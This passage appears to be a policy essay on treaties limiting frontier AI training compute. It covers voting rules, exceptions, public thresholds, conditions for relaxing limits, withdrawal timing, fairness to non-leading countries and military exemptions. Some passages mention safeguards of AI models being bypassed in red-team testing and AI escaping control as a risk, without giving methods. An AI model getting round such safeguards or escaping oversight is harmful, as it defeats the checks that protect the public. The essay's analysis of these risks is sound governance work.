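The voting rule matters because a deadlock over a compute limit effectively loosens it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years developers can stay within the same limit and train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much compute. Requiring unanimity to change the limit therefore helps any government that wants a looser one. A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless members voted to stop the reduction.

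International oversight also needs rules for granting exceptions. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let two-thirds of the agency's executive council permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. On a council of 15, that would take ten votes, so any six members could block an exception. A leading power with five loyal partners could therefore block every exception that might help a competitor.

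The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, suggests a fairer method. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without a new round of ratification. If they can't reach consensus, they need a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change binds all members six months later. An AI treaty could similarly require majorities of both the states that host frontier runs and those that don't. As long as the United States and China were the only states in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto, and they would be unlikely to join without it.

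Whoever sets the threshold should also publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the secrecy of the American review of models before release, and points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. If a threshold is secret, developers don't know what they must comply with, and other governments can't tell whether officials are applying it evenly.

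Governments may postpone all of this until after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaties in advance, with red lines that states could adopt quickly in a crisis, and giving safety institutes formal emergency powers. Without such preparation, governments would have to improvise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the 24 hours before the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, after Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding.

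### Loosening the limits and leaving

States are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight earlier agreements on arms and the environment and finds that none specifies what must be achieved before its limits lapse. They mostly provide for members that want to leave early.

Finke compares several possible conditions for raising a compute limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety. A period without accidents is weak evidence that raising the limit would be safe, since the models under the limit would be less capable than those that followed. Anyone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause an accident. Scher and colleagues would wait for a scientific consensus on how to align superintelligent systems with human aims, strong controls on misuse, and a global project under international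 monitoring. These conditions are more closely related to the purpose of the limit, but governments could argue for years about whether anyone had met them.

One of Finke's examples shows how hard it would be to certify safety. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agency that had relied on the earlier result would have raised the limit too soon.

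Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes control. If the members didn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This seems sensible for a problem that nobody yet knows how to define, but the default favours the least patient member, because the limit lapses unless members agree to extend it. Expiry could also be abrupt. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run after five years would be equivalent to one 243 times as large at the start. A developer that returned at once to runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could then produce a model far beyond any that safety researchers had been able to study under the limit.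 The gradual increases that Finke envisages would avoid such a jump. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, raised about eightfold each year, would take three years to reach 5 × 10^26.

A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete, and bases the period on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre. That notice period suits a government responding to a newcomer, but is less suitable if the United States or China leaves, because they already have the data centres. With 100,000 H100s, either could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP about a month after its notice expired, so its former partners would have about five months from the date of notice to react.

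### Equal rules and unequal starting points

The most serious objection to strict limits comes from countries that have no frontier runs. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would now affect mainly companies in the United States and China, but that would change as computing gets cheaper. At 40% utilisation, such a run takes about 69 million H100-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $4.3 million after ten years, and universities in Brazil or Nigeria could afford it. By then the ban would bind thousands of institutions that had no part in creating the danger, while the United States and China would keep the companies, the experts and perhaps the models they had built before the ban.

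Earlier arms treaties give other countries reason to be wary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, at least until they fulfil a promise to negotiate disarmament, and India, which considers the treaty discriminatory, has always refused to join. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, after failing to obtain equality. Finke counts the naval treaty as a relative success, but Japan's withdrawal suggests that unequal limits last only as long as the country with the lower limit accepts them.

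Advocates of limits can reply that a dangerous training run is just as dangerous when a latecomer does it. They can add that countries without frontier developers would suffer most of the harm from a worldwide disaster, and so would gain the most if the leaders stopped. These are good replies to the claim that a limit is unfair simply because it comes late, but they don't justify letting the leaders keep their advantage. Under MIRI's plan, people could keep using existing models, so the countries with the best ones would stay ahead for as long as the ban lasted.

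Sharing the benefits might make up for some of this. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its early limits and later a fund to help pay for the change. An AI treaty could instead guarantee access to approved models on equal terms, since a similar delay would allow ten years of dangerous runs. The American order of June 2026, which shut foreigners out of two models overnight, shows why such a promise would need to be binding.

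Several proposals would let only a joint international laboratory train models above the threshold. This removes the national advantage if all members control the laboratory, but it concentrates a great deal of power there. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their rules.

Some governments may also doubt that the rich countries have identified the right danger. In the interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg and Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discuss how differently governments in the developing world and in the leading AI countries perceive the risks. China hopes to benefit from such differences. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that China wants to build its own institutions for AI governance, which could leave the world with two sets of thresholds.

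The objection is much weaker against the lighter degrees of oversight. A duty to report accidents or declare large runs would add only some paperwork for a country that catches up later. Inspection is a greater burden, since poorer states may find it expensive to host, and so is authorisation if the leading countries control the council that grants it. The objection seems to me decisive against a permanent ban that left the leading countries' models in use, but much less so if the ban expired unless both groups of countries renewed it.

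### Whether military runs can be exempt

Trager and colleagues limited their plan to civilian AI, which makes it easier for states to sign. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models too. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the treaty's stability depend on verifying that all parties comply, which would be hard to reconcile with an exemption for armed forces.

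An exemption based on purpose would probably ruin a ban, because a government could avoid the treaty by giving a company a defence contract, and its rivals would expect it to.

The lighter duties need no exemption. The missile agreement of 1988 covered some of each side's most secret weapons, and it worked because the notice contained so little information. The defence ministry in the earlier example could declare the date and size of its run without describing the model. It might still refuse, because it would lose the advantage of surprise.

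Outside evaluation and inspection are harder to impose on armed forces, because testers who measured how well a military model could hack would learn what it could attack. A limited exemption might suit both sides better than a general one. Each state could keep a sealed military site with a fixed number of chips, and inspectors would check the number and the power supply without seeing what the chips computed. At 40% utilisation, 800 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a year, so a state couldn't hide a frontier run at a site of that size, but it could complete the biotechnology firm's run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP there in half a day.
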